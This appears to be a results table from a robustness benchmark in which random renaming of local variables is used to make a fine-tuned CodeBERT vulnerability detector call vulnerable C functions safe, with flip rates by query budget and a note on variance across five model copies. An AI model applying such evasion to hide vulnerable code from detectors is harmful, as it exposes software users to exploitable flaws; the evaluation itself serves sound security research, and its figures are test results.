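|---|---|
| Task and data | vulnerability detection in C, benchmark version 1.0, hidden part, with archive hash |
| Model | CodeBERT, fine-tuned copy 1 of 5, with hash of the weights |
| Attack | random renaming of local variables, reference code version 1.0, seed 1 |
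| Attacker's goal and knowledge | make the model call a vulnerable function safe; sees confidence scores |
| Vulnerable functions detected before the attack | 2,100 of 3,000 (70.0%) |
| Fixed versions correctly called safe | 2,580 of 3,000 (86.0%) |
| Valid flips within 100 queries | 260 of 2,100 (12.4%) |
| Valid flips within 1,000 queries | 529 of 2,100 (25.2%) |
| Valid flips within 3,000 queries | 630 of 2,100 (30.0%) |
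| 95% interval for the last figure | 28.0% to 32.0%, treating functions as independent |
| Lowest and highest result among the five copies | 26.4% and 34.1% |
| Same attack on the public part | 29.3% |
| Vulnerable functions still detected after the attack | 1,470 of 3,000 (49.0%) |
| Validity | every counted flip compiled and passed its tests; 58 other flips rejected |
| Flags | none; doubling the budget adds 0.4 points |
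| Raw results | one row per function, without the hidden code |

The results vary more between the five copies than the confidence interval suggests. To show that a new attack was better, another team would have to run it on the same five copies. Reaching 33% on a CodeBERT that the team had fine-tuned itself would not be enough.
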